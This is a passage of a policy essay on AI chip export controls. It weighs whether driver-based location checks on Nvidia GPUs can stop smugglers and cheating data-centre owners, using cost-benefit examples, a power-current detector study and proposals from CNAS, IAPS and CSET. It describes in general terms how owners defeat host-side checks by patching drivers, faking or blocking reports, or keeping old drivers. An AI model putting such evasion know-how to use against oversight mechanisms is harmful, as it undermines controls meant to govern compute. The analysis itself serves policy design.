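A GeForce owner who removed a restriction might save the difference in price between two cards, but smugglers can make far more. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that shipments ranged from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, has mapped routes through universities and South-East Asia, and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer.

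Large operators can also hire people to do what volunteers did in their spare time, and one patch can serve a whole cluster, as the Tsinghua group's did. A state could go further and steal Nvidia's source code. AleksandarK reports in *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* that the data Lapsus$ stole in 2022 included driver and firmware source code. Rohlf thinks governments should assume that hostile states will try such theft.

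However, a smuggler might only need to block a location check's reports, not tamper with the check itself. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests treating a chip that stops reporting as a lead for investigators. But Grunewald says the buyer is usually a shell company or distributor in a third country, and the shell companies then disappear. Investigators would learn from the missing report which buyer to look for, and perhaps which other chips it had bought, but not where the chip had gone.

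### What can an owner lose?

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. An owner who can defeat a check, and would profit from doing so, may still leave it alone for fear of being caught. GeForce owners had little to fear, because Nvidia didn't inspect home computers to see how many video streams they were encoding, and the worst likely result of patching the encoding library was a crash or a delayed security update.

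A data centre has more to lose than a gamer because it may need Nvidia's support and next year's chips. Nvidia has already made its monitoring tool a condition for non-American neoclouds. There are also far fewer data centres than gamers, so inspectors can visit some of them. Red Hat's customers were in a similar position when they wanted to hide KVM.

Large operators also need driver updates, for security fixes and for new versions of Nvidia's software. Each update gives the vendor a chance to change the check. But a company with its own engineers could probably get around the new check faster than the volunteers do, or keep an old driver on the chips it wanted to hide. CNAS proposes a security module in the chip that would stop the chip from working without current firmware and software. This would prevent a company from relying on an old driver, but only because the chip, rather than the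 host, would decide whether to run.

Investigators can also look for evidence that never passes through the host. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a coil to measure the electric current supplied to a GPU, and fitted a detector to the current during permitted work, either idling or running finished models. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded intervals of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the detector found all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

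A patched driver can change the coil's reading only by changing what the GPU does. But somebody has to install the coil and supervise the recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector may miss later training without any sign of a problem. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate with confidence, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

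### When does tampering pay?

Tampering is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the cost of the work plus the expected penalty, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting loss. The figures in this example are invented for illustration.

Suppose a hobbyist wants to encode more videos and would otherwise spend $300 on a used professional card. Applying someone else's patch takes an evening, which the hobbyist values at $50.

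In a hypothetical case, a cloud company and a smuggler's shell company each want to hide 1,000 chips from a location check that depends on the driver. Each would make an extra $20,000 per chip by sending the chips to China, but would have to spend $2 million developing a way to fake the reports. Both would keep the gain even if discovered. Discovery would end the cloud company's legitimate business, worth $300 million, while the shell company would lose only $5 million of unsold stock.

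| | Hobbyist | Cloud company | Shell company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $300 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost of the work | $50 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Chance of discovery | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |
| Loss after discovery | $500 | $300 million | $5 million |
| Expected penalty | $0.50 | $30 million | $2.5 million |
| Net result | about $250 gain | $12 million loss | $15.5 million gain |

Cheating would bring the cloud company and the shell company the same gain at the same technical cost, but only the shell company would come out ahead, even though investigators are five times as likely to catch it.

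The cloud company would lose money on average by tampering if the chance of discovery were above 6 per cent. Discovery requires a check to produce a warning and somebody to investigate it. If half of all tampering produces a warning and officials investigate one warning in five, the chance of discovery is 10 per cent. If they investigate one in ten, it falls to 5 per cent, and the company would make an average of $3 million by cheating. Transformer describes the resources of BIS, which would do much of this work, as "extremely constrained". Extra inspectors might therefore deter more cheating than a better driver check.

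The cost of the work matters less because the owner pays most of it only once. Spread over 1,000 chips, it comes to $2,000 per chip, and over 10,000 chips, $200. Rohlf argued that a governance function should force an attacker to spend more for each extra chip, for example by having to extract a different key from every one. If that cost $20,000 per chip, the shell company would spend its whole $20 million gain on the work and lose money overall.

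### Preventing use, detecting tampering and raising its cost

A driver check can prevent forbidden use by people who don't control the host, don't know how to defeat the check or don't want to break the rules, but it can't reliably stop a determined owner.

The driver also cannot reliably detect that somebody has altered it, because an altered driver can report that it is unaltered. Evidence of tampering has to come from elsewhere, such as a signed report from the card (attestation), a sales record, a power meter or an inspector. Even attestation is imperfect, since researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the protected hardware it relies on. The driver can still supply information for others to compare. An owner who fakes a report then has to keep it consistent with everything else investigators know about the chip.

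A driver check makes cheating more expensive, but usually by a fixed amount that a large operator can afford. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* raises this concern about using Nvidia's management software to limit how many chips work together. The software already has a lot of information about how a cluster is set up, but the researchers were unsure whether it could enforce a limit without creating cheap ways to tamper.

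How much these weaknesses matter depends on the owner. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a "minimally adversarial" one, owners spend little on attacks and badly want to avoid discovery. In a "covertly adversarial" one, they will spend a lot but still want to keep the attacks secret. In an "openly adversarial" one, they will spend a lot and don't care about being discovered. The cloud company in the example is somewhere between the first two, and the shell company is close to the third.

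Longview thinks governance functions in chips are most useful against covert cheats. In its view, other methods are enough for ordinary companies, while nothing in a chip is likely to stop a hostile state that doesn't mind being seen to cheat. If so, a driver check might seem useless, because it isn't needed for ordinary companies and covert cheats can get round it.

Even a report that an owner could fake helps inspectors decide where to go first, since they can't regularly visit every site. IAPS thinks methods that are easy to fake, such as satellite positioning, are probably good enough for owners who are very worried about getting caught, but not for anyone with a moderate incentive to cheat. The same is probably true of driver checks.

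### Nvidia's incentives and a regulator's

Nvidia's long tolerance of the encoding patch suggests that it may have accepted a good deal of cheating because its restrictions still made money. The Nvidia cases might underestimate how effective a driver check could be if a vendor really tried. Nvidia put more effort into the mining limiter, so it is the best evidence on this point, but miners still defeated it.

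A regulator may be able to tolerate much less circumvention than Nvidia can. If 3 per cent of customers defeated the encoding cap, Nvidia would hardly notice. But a check that failed on 3 per cent of 100,000 AI chips could miss an entire training run that an agreement was meant to control, because 3,000 chips are enough for the reportable run in the earlier example. Export controls lose their effect more gradually. Each smuggled chip adds a little to China's computing capacity, so stopping half of them would still help.

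Nvidia also had a direct financial interest in its restrictions. It might lose the sale of a Quadro when someone unlocked a GeForce card, whereas it has already sold the chip by the time a smuggler defeats an export check. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) argues that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but he had dropped that position by the Senate hearing in December 2026.

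This conflict of interest matters because, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, companies rather than the government would receive the location data under the Chip Security Act. This arrangement protects customers' privacy, but it also lets a company that wants further sales judge which evidence is credible enough to report.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University's CSET, recommends that an independent, BIS-certified organisation run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner.

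A chip designer might want a restriction to be easy to remove. The Chinese company Biren lowered the published bandwidth of its BR100 chip after American export rules threatened its access to foreign manufacturing. Hackaday's *Chinese chips are being artificially slowed to dodge US export regulations* (2022) reported that some researchers thought Biren might be disabling parts of the chip in a way it could later reverse. There is no comparable evidence about Nvidia's AI chips, but a regulator who relies on a vendor's restriction needs to know who can remove it.

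The incentives are mixed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that reliable checks could help Nvidia sell to countries that might otherwise face export controls and stop customers from using gaming cards in data centres. Nvidia is also under political pressure. When it announced the requirement for neoclouds, it said it was looking for a chief compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

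### The restrictions that nobody removed

The encoding cap, the passthrough block and the older vGPU checks are well known because users defeated them. A restriction that worked, or that nobody cared about, would be much less documented, so these cases don't show that driver restrictions always fail.

Suppose Nvidia's driver has contained 30 restrictions, and users tried to remove five of them and succeeded with four. The failure rate would be 13 per cent for all the restrictions, but 80 per cent for those that users tried to remove. The higher figure is the better guide to a governance check, because some owners would certainly want to remove the check. Nobody knows the real numbers. A proper estimate would need a list of Nvidia's driver restrictions compiled by someone who didn't know which ones users had removed.

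The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because some restrictions that appear to have held may have failed in private. Hobbyists publish their patches, but a business that depends on one has good reason to keep it secret. NiceHash never revealed how it had defeated the mining limiter, and a smuggler would be even less likely to explain a method for faking location reports.

The three cases also involve one vendor, closely related drivers and overlapping groups of users, so they are weaker evidence than failures at three different companies would be.

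Selection bias barely weakens the claim that an owner can falsify a check on the host, because that claim follows from how computers work. The Nvidia cases also show that amateurs could do it with modest resources. They tell us much less about how often owners will bother, and almost nothing about what happens when the owner is a large company subject to inspections.

### Are driver checks a good first step?

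The best argument for checking in software is speed, and it would also be inexpensive. IAPS estimates that a location check with no new hardware would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer attributes a higher estimate to IAPS, $2.5–12.5 million a year for a wide network of 100 to 500 servers costing about $25,000 a year each. Both amounts are small compared with $1 billion of smuggled chips.

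New hardware takes much longer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip, acknowledges that designing and making new hardware typically takes years and replacing older chips takes even longer. Meanwhile, vendors keep selling chips without governance functions. An imperfect check now could also show regulators how often networks fail, how many warnings are false and how customers react. CSET recommends a testing period in which companies choose their own methods, after which BIS could require the best ones.

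One reply is that even a check introduced quickly could leave the decision to firmware instead of the driver. CNAS's own first step is a firmware update that would link an exported chip to a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also rates firmware licensing as easy to introduce on existing chips within a year. Because the card verifies its firmware, this would be harder to defeat than a driver check. It still might not be secure enough against hostile owners, and CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security.

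Location checks could improve in a similar way. Longview describes an early prototype that trusts the host's processor, and suggests having Nvidia's hardware sign the replies instead. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's chips already contain the key needed for this. If he is right, there is little reason to keep the prototype's weaker design for long.

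A more serious objection is that a weak check could make the problem worse if governments relied on it too much. CNAS suggests rewarding chip companies for security features by relaxing some export restrictions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes the same opportunity but warns that governments might first need extremely high confidence in the checks, which a driver check can't provide. If officials approved the sale of 10,000 chips because software on the buyer's computers would report the chips' location, a dishonest buyer would get chips it could not otherwise have bought.

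CNAS avoids this problem in the first stage of its proposal, which would add the firmware licence only to exports that would go ahead anyway. The same rule would suit driver checks. Before approving a sale, an official could ask whether it would still be acceptable if every report from the buyer's computers were false.
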